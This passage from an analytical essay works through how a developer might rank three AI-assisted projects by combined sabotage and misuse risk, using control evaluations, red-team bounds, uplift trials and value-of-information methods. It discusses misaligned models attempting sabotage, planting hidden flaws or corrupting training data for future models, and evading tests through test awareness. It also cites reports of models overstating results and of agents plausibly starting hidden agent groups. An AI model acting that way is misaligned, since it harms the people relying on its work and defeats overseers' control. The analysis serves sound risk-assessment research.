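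The results of uplift trials can reach the scale of a single task, but only through a long chain. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues put the benefit of AI access at no more than 6.9 percentage points. Under GovAI's model, a benefit of that size for every science graduate would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.2 percentage points. Suppose, as in the earlier vaccine example, that a task's results would stay useful to attackers for two years, with a 1 percent chance of conferring the capability and a 5 percent chance of reaching them. The output term is then

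0.002 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000002, or 2 in a million

Only the 6.9 points came from a trial, so the trial's 97.5 percent confidence level applies to that number alone. The developer can't claim 97.5 percent confidence that the output term is below 2 in a million.

Converting SaferAI's dollar figures into probabilities of large losses requires an assumption about how damage is spread over events. In its ransom scenario, expected damage without AI is $102 million a year. By Markov's inequality, the chance of at least $1 billion in damage in a year is at most about 10 percent, but the true chance is probably far lower because the total consists of many small attacks. Murray and colleagues want risk models to support statements such as being 90 percent confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion, but this is different from a 90 percent chance of a billion-dollar attack.

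Anthropic's ratings are the hardest to convert because doing so requires a numerical range and then a way to divide a company's risk among very different tasks.

### Adding upper bounds

Suppose a developer has made all the necessary conversions and is 95 percent confident that a task's misalignment term is at most 20 in a million, and also 95 percent confident that its output term is at most 30 in a million. The sum of the bounds is 50 in a million, but the developer can't be 95 percent confident in it, because either bound could be wrong. If each has at most a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10 percent:

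P(M + O > 50 in a million) ≤ P(M > 20 in a million) + P(O > 30 in a million) ≤ 5% + 5% = 10%

The sum therefore holds with at least 90 percent confidence, even if the errors are related, for example because the same overconfident expert supplied both figures. If the errors were independent, the chance that both bounds hold would be only slightly higher, at 0.95², or 90.25 percent.

The sum of two 95 percent upper bounds can be too low as often as 10 percent of the time. Suppose each term is usually 1 in a million but has a 5 percent chance of being 1 in 1,000, and the two are never high together. Then 1 in a million is a correct 95 percent upper bound for each term, but the total exceeds 2 in a million in 10 percent of cases.

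To be 95 percent confident in the sum, the developer can set each bound at 97.5 percent confidence, or one at 99 percent and the other at 96 percent, as long as the two chances of error add up to no more than 5 percent. For a red team with no success in 300 independent attempts, moving from 95 to 97.5 percent confidence raises the upper bound on p from 1.0 to 1.2 percent. The laboratory trial's bound of 6.9 points needs no adjustment because it already holds with 97.5 percent confidence.

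The requirement becomes stricter when the developer builds each term from separately bounded factors. With four factors in the misalignment term and four in the output term, each bound must hold with about 99.4 percent confidence for the total to hold with 95 percent confidence. For the red team's 300 attempts, this only raises the bound on p to 1.7 percent. But most of the other factors rest on expert judgement, and a well-calibrated expert would be wrong about only one in 160 bounds set at 99.4 percent confidence. Murray and colleagues note the same difficulty in safety cases, where high confidence in the main claim requires extremely high confidence in every subclaim.

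The catastrophe increment is M + O − B, where B is the protection the finished work provides. An upper bound on the increment therefore needs upper bounds on M and O but a lower bound on B. If the developer instead subtracts the most protection that a set of software patches could provide, the result may be far below the true increment.

AI evaluations often produce lower bounds where a safety argument needs upper bounds. According to Engadget, AISI warned that the Zero Energy results show the models' minimum capabilities. Raising the confidence level doesn't turn a lower bound into an upper bound, so the developer needs a separate argument that the capability elicitation was thorough.

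### Doubt about the bound itself

A developer who is 95 percent sure that a probability is at most one in a million still has to decide what number to use. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem for software that must work when called on, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

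The main example in Bishop and colleagues' paper is Sizewell B, a British reactor licensed in the early 1990s. Its software protection system was originally supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review then found that a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of defence. According to the paper, part of the reasoning seemed to be that people were reasonably confident in the stronger claim, so they could safely treat the weaker one as true. Bishop and colleagues examine when such reasoning is justified.

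Let p be the unknown probability of failure, and suppose an expert believes with probability 1 − x that p is at most y. The expert can say nothing else about p. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of p over everything the expert considers possible:

- With probability 1 − x, p is at most y. This adds at most (1 − x) × y to the average.
- With probability x, p is greater than y and could be as high as 1. This adds at most x.

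The worst case is therefore

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy

If y is one in a million and x is 5 percent, the result is 0.05000095, or about 5 percent. A developer who knows only that a one-in-a-million risk estimate has a 95 percent chance of being true can't rule out a risk 50,000 times higher.

The result can never be smaller than x, so strengthening the claim without reducing the doubt barely lowers it. If y fell from one in a million to one in a trillion, the worst case would still be 5 percent. Bishop and colleagues calculate that to treat one failure in 1,000 as certain, an expert would need 99.91 percent confidence that the true figure is below one in 10,000.

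For a control evaluation, p is the chance that an attempt at harm succeeds, and the 5 percent applies to p, not to the whole misalignment term. The earlier invented values were 10 percent for the chance that the model is misaligned, 5 percent for the chance of an attempt, and 1 percent for the chance that a successful attempt leads to catastrophe. Multiplying these by a p of 5 percent gives a misalignment term of 2.5 in a million. The true term could be larger if misalignment is more likely in the cases where the safeguards fail, as in the earlier example of strong covert capabilities.

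Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reached a similar formula from a different starting point. They considered reports that put the chance of a disaster at, for example, one in a billion, and argued that such a figure only holds if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

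Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

This formula gives Bishop and colleagues' worst case if disaster is certain whenever the claim fails. Ord and colleagues treat the chance of disaster in that case as a separate number to estimate. They also consider doubt about whether the argument is sound, which differs slightly from doubt about the claim because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. If a developer has 5 percent doubt about an argument that the risk is one in a million, and thinks the chance of harm would be one in 1,000 if the argument were flawed, the estimated risk is about 51 in a million, compared with about 5 percent in the worst case.

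The chance that an argument is flawed is hard to estimate but rarely negligible. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a particle accelerator safety analysis that used about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk. The accelerator had been running for five years before other researchers found and corrected a flaw in the safety argument.

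*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a 2017 legal paper, reports a more extreme example, in which Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of a later accelerator, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that low is of almost no use to a decision-maker, except to show that any remaining risk comes from errors in the argument.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues agree that this can happen in general, but point out that when the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower but could be much higher. Another objection is that their own argument may be wrong. They reply that even if the chance of this were 90 percent, a stated risk of one in a billion should still rise to about one in 10 million.

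### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Critics can object that the 5 percent figure is implausibly high, because an expert who doubts that p is below one in a million usually thinks it might be one in 100,000 or one in 1,000, not that every attempt would succeed. Bishop and colleagues accept this objection and call the formula too conservative to be useful when it relies on prior belief alone. They ask what evidence would justify a lower figure.

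Successful operation is the most powerful kind of evidence considered in the paper. A single failure-free demand proves that p isn't exactly 1, and a long series makes any high value of p implausible. The paper derives a new worst case for each number of failure-free demands. The table applies the paper's formula to a red team's attempts at harm, starting from 95 percent confidence that p is at most one in a million.

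| Attempts without a success | Worst-case chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 in a million |
| 10 | 1,800 in a million |
| 300 | 64 in a million |
| 3,000 | 7 in a million |

Three hundred clean attempts therefore reduce the worst case almost 800-fold. On their own, the same attempts would support only an upper bound of 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. The combined result is much stronger because the developer was already 95 percent confident for other reasons, such as an analysis of the safeguards, and the attempts only had to address the remaining doubt. If the developer's initial confidence came from those same attempts, using them again would count the evidence twice.

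Bishop and colleagues assume that the test cases represent real use and that testers notice every failure. Neither assumption is safe for a misaligned AI. Suppose 4 of the 5 percentage points of doubt concern whether the red team is as able as the model, and 1 concerns how well the safeguards handle the kinds of attack already tried. More attempts by the same red team can remove most of that 1 point but none of the other 4, so the worst case stays at about 4 percent whether the team makes 300 attempts or 3 million.

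A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt that testing leaves. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes, because it used three arguments. The first was that such black holes would decay. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and any danger would already have shown up from collisions in nature. If they could lose it, the survival of certain stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. Similarly, a developer might argue both that its safeguards would stop an attempt and that the task gives the model no access to anything important. If each argument has an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25 percent. But the second argument adds little if the same engineers misunderstood the same system in making both.

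Sometimes there may be reason to think that failure is impossible, as in Bishop and colleagues' example of very simple software that someone has formally verified. Suppose an expert is 95 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 500 in a million. If the expert can't say more, 1,000 failure-free demands bring the worst case down to 519 in a million, and no number of further demands can bring it below 500. If 90 of the 95 percentage points reflect a belief that the software has no faults at all, the same 1,000 demands bring it down to 27 in a million. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2016) reduces the pessimism further by excluding sets of prior beliefs that would seem generally unreasonable. An AI model with wide access to a company's computers is nothing like simple verified software, but a narrow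 task whose only result is a number that people can check independently might come closer.

The worst case for one attempt, 5 percent, also shouldn't be treated as the independent chance of success on each attempt in a long series. It rests on the belief that either every attempt succeeds or almost none do, as with a persistent gap in the safeguards. Under that belief, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is still about 5 percent. Bishop and colleagues warn that each question needs its own worst case, because a belief that is pessimistic for one measure may not be pessimistic for another.

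Comparing tasks can make some of this doubt irrelevant. Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. The catastrophe increment is also a difference, so it excludes any danger that is equally likely with and without the task. If a developer would use the same safeguards for three projects, doubt about those safeguards raises p for all three. The order of the projects' misalignment terms would then depend mainly on how likely the model is to attempt harm in each project and how much damage a successful attempt would do.

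### Means, medians and bounds

If an analyst can give a probability distribution over the possible values, the developer no longer needs to assume the worst about everything outside a bound. It still has to choose a single number from the distribution.

Suppose an estimate of a task's risk has a median of one in a million and a 90 percent interval that extends a factor of 100 in each direction, from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. If the distribution is lognormal, its width on a logarithmic scale is

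σ = ln(100) / 1.645 ≈ 2.8

and its mean is

mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ median × 50

The mean is therefore about 50 in a million. Nearly 90 percent of it comes from the highest 5 percent of possible values. If the interval extended only a factor of 10 each way, the mean would be less than three times the median.

When distributions are this wide, the choice of summary statistic can change how the tasks rank. The table compares three invented lognormal estimates, in chances per million.

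| Task | 90% interval | Median | Mean | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 to 100 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| B | 3.3 to 30 | 10 | 12.5 | 30 |
| C | 3.3 to 120 | 20 | 36 | 120 |

Task A looks safest by the median, most dangerous by the mean and second safest by the upper bound. All three calculations are correct, but the developer should rank tasks by the mean, as with GovAI's simulations.

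Means are also easier to combine, because the mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means. If a task's misalignment and output terms both looked like task A's estimate, the mean total would be 100 in a million, however the two were related. Medians don't add this way. If the two terms were independent, the median total would be about 5 in a million, not the 2 in a million you get by adding their medians, because the total is large whenever either term is.

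The mean's weakness is that it depends on the extreme upper end of the distribution, which experts find hardest to judge. For this reason, Bishop and colleagues do not ask experts for very small tail probabilities. Narrowing task A's interval from a factor of 100 to a factor of 50 would reduce its mean from 50 to 17 in a million, placing it below task C. The developer should therefore check whether a ranking changes under other reasonable interval widths, and treat tasks that keep changing places as tied.

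### Comparing a bound with a best guess

The easiest mistake is to use an upper bound for one term and a best guess for the other, because control evaluations lead to upper bounds on the misalignment term, while GovAI's bioterrorism model gives central estimates for misuse.

Suppose one task has only sabotage risk, another has only misuse risk, and an honest analyst would give both the same distribution as task A. A safety team reports the 95 percent upper bound for sabotage, 100 in a million. A misuse team reports its best guess, the median of 1 in a million. The first task appears a hundred times as dangerous as the second, although their risks are identical. A developer that combined evidence this way would keep choosing tasks with misuse risk over tasks with sabotage risk, without learning which kind of risk was larger.

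A bound also depends on the amount of testing. A project with 3,000 failed attacks gets a bound on p ten times lower than one with 300, even if the safeguards are equally good. Ranking projects by their bounds therefore partly ranks them by how much they were tested. This may be reasonable if the developer wants to reward evidence, but it doesn't estimate which project is safer.

Bounds are better for deciding whether a task is acceptable at all. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that each combines firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic estimates of the wider risk. A developer could similarly reject any task whose upper bound exceeds a fixed limit, then rank the remaining tasks by their means.

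The developer would have to convert any bounds into means for the ranking, which requires a prior. If a red team has failed in all 300 attempts, and the developer began by treating every success rate as equally likely, the mean of p is 1/302, or 0.33 percent. This is about a third of the 95 percent upper bound. A different standard prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100 percent, would halve the mean to 0.17 percent. Both figures assume that the red team is as able as the model, so the developer has to account for its doubt about that separately.

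### Giving a verbal rating a range

A verbal rating can't be used in any of these calculations until someone gives it a numerical range. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues use as an example, scores threats in a standard way and plots categories of impact against categories of likelihood, so that readers can compare a pandemic with a cyberattack. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly give each of their likelihood levels a defined band of odds. Anthropic has published no such bands for its ratings.

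Suppose "low" means somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. In chances per million, the range is 10 to 1,000, and the developer could reasonably represent it by several numbers:

- The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 100.
- The mean is about 215 if every value is equally likely on a logarithmic scale.
- The mean is 505 if every value is equally likely on an ordinary scale.
- The upper limit is 1,000.

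If a task's misalignment term is "low" and its output term has a mean of 300 in a million, misuse is the larger danger under the first two choices and sabotage is larger under the last two. The choice of range has an even bigger effect. If "low" instead meant 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, all four numbers would fall by a factor of ten, and misuse would be larger in every case.

The range should therefore come from the people who gave the rating, preferably before they know how it will affect the choice of task. They should also say whether the rating covers severity as well as likelihood, as Anthropic's ratings for weapons appear to, because a rating that combines the two can't be converted into a probability even with a range.

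## Three tasks ranked by combined risk

Once every estimate is a mean probability, the developer can compare its three projects directly. The comparison below uses invented numbers, all for the same definition of catastrophe and the same period. The chance that the model is misaligned, q, starts at 1 percent for all three.

| Project | Chance that a misaligned model attempts harm (a) | Chance that an attempt succeeds (p) | Chance that a success leads to catastrophe (h) | Output term (O), per billion |
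|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety experiments | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Software patching | 10% | 5% | 0.1% | 200 |
| Vaccine design | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1,000 |

For the safety experiments, the misalignment term is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 100 in a billion. The same multiplication for the other projects gives these totals, in chances per billion:

| Project | Misalignment term | Output term | Total |
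|---|---|---|---|
| Safety experiments | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Software patching | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Vaccine design | 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |

A team that studied only sabotage would call vaccine design the safest project and safety experiments the most dangerous. Adding the output term reverses the order completely, and vaccine design becomes ten times as risky as the safety experiments. (The totals leave out the protection that the finished work provides, which could make a project safer than doing nothing.)

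### How the order depends on q

The misalignment term grows in proportion to q, while the output term stays the same. Two projects therefore have equal totals when

q = difference in O / difference in a × p × h

For the safety experiments, a × p × h is 10,000 in a billion, and for patching it is 5,000 in a billion. Their output terms differ by 199 in a billion, so the two tasks swap ranks when q is 199/(10,000 − 5,000), or about 4 percent. By the same calculation, safety experiments and vaccines swap ranks at about 12.5 percent, and patching and vaccines at about 27 percent.

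| Chance that the model is misaligned | Order, from safest |
|---|---|
| Below 4% | Safety experiments, patching, vaccines |
| 4% to 12.5% | Patching, safety experiments, vaccines |
| 12.5% to 27% | Patching, vaccines, safety experiments |
| Above 27% | Vaccines, patching, safety experiments |

If the developer is unsure about q, it should use the average, because the totals are linear in q. Suppose half the staff think q is 1 percent and would choose safety experiments, while the other half think it is 30 percent and would choose vaccines. If the developer has no reason to trust either group more, it should use the average of 15.5 percent, at which the safest project is patching, which neither group would have picked.

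A weakness shared by all three projects' safeguards would have the same effect as a higher q. If attempts at harm were four times as likely to succeed in every project, patching would overtake the safety experiments even with q at 1 percent.

### Where each input could come from

Neither control evaluations nor uplift studies measure q, since each assumes how the model behaves. Even if both were perfect and the developer knew every other number exactly, it could not tell which of the three projects was safest. Toxicologists have a similar problem. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* points out that testing a chemical's toxicity does not reduce uncertainty about people's exposure to it.

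| Input | Study that could supply it | What experts must judge |
|---|---|---|
| q | None directly, though alignment tests and incident records give partial evidence | The value itself |
| a | Counts of misbehaviour in simulated versions of each project | Whether the model would behave the same way in real work |
| p | A control evaluation of each project | Whether the red team is as able as the model |
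| h | None | The value itself |
| r (first factor of O) | Records of leaks and of who has access | How many of the people reached could and would do harm |
| u (second factor of O) | An uplift study in which participants receive the project's results | How attackers differ from participants, and how often an attack becomes a catastrophe |

Estimating *a* requires a simulated project as long and as hard as the real one. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay from April 2026, suggests that models are especially likely to cheat on very hard or impossible tasks and when they work alone for long stretches. Behaviour seen in tests also may not occur elsewhere. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) proposes looking for real incidents in publicly available information. Such incidents would be a useful check, but estimating *a* from their number also requires knowing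 how many similar tasks went well.

Published judgements about q are scarce and hard to compare. *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives a subjective probability of about 25 percent that a model somewhat above human level, trained with methods that were standard at the time, would behave well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. At that value, patching and vaccines would be almost tied, with totals of 1,450 and 1,500 in a billion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes, in words rather than numbers, that the AI agents it examined inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start small groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. That wording could fit any row of the table of crossing points.

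The definition of misalignment matters as much as the estimate. *My picture of the present in AI* describes current models as prone to overstating their results and playing down errors, but not as plotting against people. The value of q is close to 100 percent if misalignment includes overstating results, but could be very small if it includes only plotting. Either definition works as long as q and a both use it, since a q of 100 percent with an a of 0.1 percent gives the same misalignment term as 1 percent with 10 percent. But a developer who combined the broad definition's q of 100 percent with the narrow definition's a of 10 percent would get 10,000 in a billion for the safety experiments instead of 100, and would wrongly choose vaccines.

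A test can limit q by showing that a model is unable to pursue its own goals covertly. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out this argument, but it also describes the leading models of 2024 as close to being capable of the necessary reasoning. The argument is therefore unlikely to hold for the models of late 2026.

A more common argument is that nobody has seen signs of serious misalignment. How far this lowers q depends on the chance, d, that a misaligned model would have shown such signs. Suppose the developer starts with a q of 10 percent and assumes that an aligned model would never show them. After seeing none, it should believe that

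q = 0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)

The safety experiments are the safest project if d is 90 percent, which lowers q to 1.1 percent, but patching is safer if d is 50 percent, which lowers q only to 5.3 percent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* observes that many of Anthropic's claims treat the absence of evidence as evidence of absence. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice the signs. Anthropic learned that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in an evaluation only through a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. He also argues that a model's awareness of being tested undermines alignment tests much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, which is the case in which d has to be high.

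### Choosing what to measure next

With limited time and money, the developer should study the inputs that could change its choice. It can start by calculating how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, before the safety experiments were no longer the safest project.

| Input | Current value | Value at which another project becomes safest |
|---|---|---|
| q | 1% | 4% |
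| a, p or h for safety experiments | 10%, 1% and 1% | Any one of them 2.5 times as high |
| O for safety experiments | 1 in a billion | 150 in a billion |
| O for patching | 200 in a billion | 51 in a billion |
| O for vaccines | 1,000 in a billion | 81 in a billion |
| a, p or h for patching or vaccines | As above | None |

As the last row shows, the safety experiments would still be safer than the patching project even if a control evaluation showed that sabotage in the patching project was impossible, because the output term for patching alone is higher than the total for the safety experiments. At this value of q, that evaluation would not help a developer decide which project to start with.

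The next step is to estimate how likely each input is to be beyond its threshold, and how much risk the developer would avoid by finding out. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to do this for health policy, using air pollution and strokes as an example. It calls the average benefit of learning one input exactly that input's "expected value of partial perfect information". The benefit arises because learning the input can change which option looks best, as *Probabilistic threshold analysis by pairwise stochastic approximation for decision-making under uncertainty* explains. According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, the benefit tends to be larger when an input is very uncertain and strongly influences the result.

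The table below applies the idea to five inputs. The beliefs are invented, but their averages match the values used so far.

| Input | What the developer believes | Chance that learning it changes the choice | Average risk avoided, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| O for patching | 20 or 380 in a billion, equally likely | 50% | 16 |
| h for safety experiments | 90% chance of 0.1%, 10% chance of 9.1% | 10% | 66 |
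| Whether the model is misaligned | 99% no, 1% yes | 1% | 70 |
| p for safety experiments | 0.5% or 1.5%, equally likely | 0% | 0 |
| O for vaccines | 100 or 1,900 in a billion, equally likely | 0% | 0 |

When deciding what to measure, the developer should consider how much risk the result could avoid as well as how likely it is to change the choice of task. The output term for patching is the input most likely to change the choice. There is a 50 percent chance that it is 20 in a billion, which would make the total for patching 70 in a billion, 31 less than for the safety experiments. Measuring it would therefore reduce expected risk by about 16 in a billion. Learning that the model is misaligned would change the choice much less often but would avoid far more risk. The totals per billion would then be 10,001 for safety experiments, 5,200 for patching and 3,000 for vaccines, so switching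 from safety experiments to vaccines would avoid 7,001. A 1 percent chance of that reduces expected risk by 70 in a billion.

Real studies give imperfect information, and Jackson and colleagues use a separate measure for its value. Suppose an alignment test detects 10 percent of misaligned models and never gives a false alarm. The test is worth a tenth of perfect knowledge, or 7 in a billion, so a thorough study of who could obtain the list of software flaws might be a better use of the money. Now suppose the test also gives a false alarm for 5 percent of aligned models. An alarm would then raise q only from 1 to 2 percent, because most alarms would be false. This is below the crossing point of 4 percent, so the test would not help choose among these three projects.

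The comparison changes if the developer has many decisions to make. Jackson and colleagues multiply the benefit per person by the number of people a decision affects. Similarly, evidence about q would inform every later task the model does, whereas a study of one software project might never be useful again. Jackson and colleagues also vary closely related inputs together, because new data about one would usually change the others. The developer should do the same with p, since a study of the safeguards the three projects share would inform all of them.

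Studies also take time. *A value of information framework* counts the delay to a decision as a drawback of testing. A month spent studying the vaccine project's risks delays the vaccines by a month. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that no single measure can capture how informative an evaluation is. If two evaluations are about equally informative, it considers only the less burdensome one necessary. The figures above can still help to eliminate studies that could not affect the decision. SaferAI's report on cyber risk, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, likewise suggests that evaluators can use risk models to find where a new benchmark would remove the most uncertainty.

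### Testing the addition

Adding the two terms assumes that sabotage and misuse are separate. But a misaligned model could also make its output more hazardous and leave the harm to other people. A control evaluation covers this only if its designers count hazardous output as a success for the red team. An uplift study misses it because the model in the study is honest. The sum therefore needs a third term:

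interaction = q × chance that a misaligned model alters its output × (O for the altered output − O for the honest output)

The interaction term could matter more than anything else in the example. Suppose a misaligned model always altered its output and made it 100 times as hazardous. At a q of 1 percent, the interaction would add 1 in a billion to the safety experiments, 198 to patching and 990 to vaccines. All the crossing points would disappear, and the safety experiments would be the safest project at every value of q. If the model altered its output one time in ten, patching would become safer than the safety experiments at about 6.6 percent instead of 4 percent, and vaccines would always be the riskiest. The interaction is largest for projects that already have a large output term, so leaving it out makes those projects look safer than they are.

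Evaluators could estimate the interaction by combining the two kinds of study. Specialists would compare how hazardous a project's output was when a red team played the misaligned model with how hazardous it was when a model did its best to follow instructions.

Double counting is less of a problem. Suppose a misaligned model adds a flaw to a hospital's software and a criminal later exploits it. The sabotage team might count the harm in h while the misuse team counts it in O. The harm belongs only in the misalignment term, because the model did not produce the flaw honestly. Even if the teams can't tell how much their estimates overlap, the true total lies between the larger term and the sum of the two. At a q of 1 percent, that gives 100 to 101 in a billion for safety experiments, 200 to 250 for patching and 1,000 to 1,020 for vaccines. These ranges don't overlap, so double counting can't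 change the ranking. At 10 percent, the ranges for safety experiments and vaccines just touch.

A project can also change the risk from later projects. Suppose the developer plans 1,000 more tasks, each with the same a, p and h as the patching project. Their misalignment terms add up to about 50,000 in a billion. If the safety experiments would expose one in ten misaligned models, and the developer would replace any exposed model with an aligned one, the later risk would fall by about 5,000 in a billion, which is about fifty times the 101 in a billion that the experiments add. The benefit comes entirely from acting on the results, because measuring q doesn't lower q on average.

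Sabotage could have the opposite effect. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists two ways a current model could help future misaligned ones, by planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting their training data. The developer should include such effects in h. Otherwise it would credit the safety experiments with making later models safer without counting the chance that the experiments make those models more dangerous.

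Automating safety experiments might add risk that neither term covers, because a system that can run them can probably run other AI experiments too, and so speed up AI development generally. Anterola and colleagues treat automated AI research separately from misuse because it has no single path to harm but could worsen several other risks. They propose a threshold for it based on the rate of AI progress instead of expected harm. In the example, the safety experiments would lose first place if the added risk from faster AI development exceeded 149 in a billion.

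There may be other routes that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that the relevant events can't all be listed for the most advanced AI systems. This makes any total incomplete, but it affects a comparison only if the unknown dangers differ between projects. They probably differ when one project needs access to live systems and another needs only an offline computer.

### Whether the ranking is too precise

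Ranking tasks needs less precision than measuring their risk, because an error that multiplies every total by the same amount leaves the order unchanged. A figure such as "101 in a billion" could be criticized as more precise than anyone's knowledge supports. The inputs here are invented, but even a real developer's estimates of q and h would be little better than guesses, and multiplying guesses does not improve them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that there is no stable scientific consensus on these systems, but it also lists ranking, as a way to decide where to spend resources, among the established uses of risk management.

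The developer can check how much error the order could survive. Suppose each total has an independent lognormal error, with a 90 percent range that extends a factor of ten in each direction. At a q of 1 percent, the chance that each comparison is correct is as follows:

| Comparison | Chance that it is correct |
|---|---|
| Safety experiments are safer than vaccines | 88% |
| Patching is safer than vaccines | 76% |
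| Safety experiments are safer than patching | 68% |

The developer has fairly good reason to put vaccines last, but little risk-based reason to prefer safety experiments to patching. It could treat those two as tied and choose the more useful one. However, the errors would not really be independent, because all three totals contain the same q. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison at several values of q and keep only the conclusions that hold across the plausible range. If it thinks q could be anything from 1 to 20 percent, it can still conclude that patching is safer than vaccines, but not where safety experiments rank.

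A ranking that fails this test still shows what people disagree about. Suppose one manager wants to begin with safety experiments and another with vaccines. If they agree on every value except q, the first must believe q is below 4 percent and the second that it is above 27 percent. They can then argue about the evidence for misalignment instead of the merits of vaccine research.

The calculation can also help a developer who can't settle on a value for q. As long as q is below 27 percent, patching is at most 199 in a billion riskier than the safest alternative. The safety experiments could be 1,051 in a billion riskier than the safest alternative if q were 25 percent, and vaccines could be 999 in a billion riskier if q were zero. Choosing patching therefore limits the extra risk from misjudging q, though it is 149 in a billion riskier than the safest alternative if q is 1 percent.
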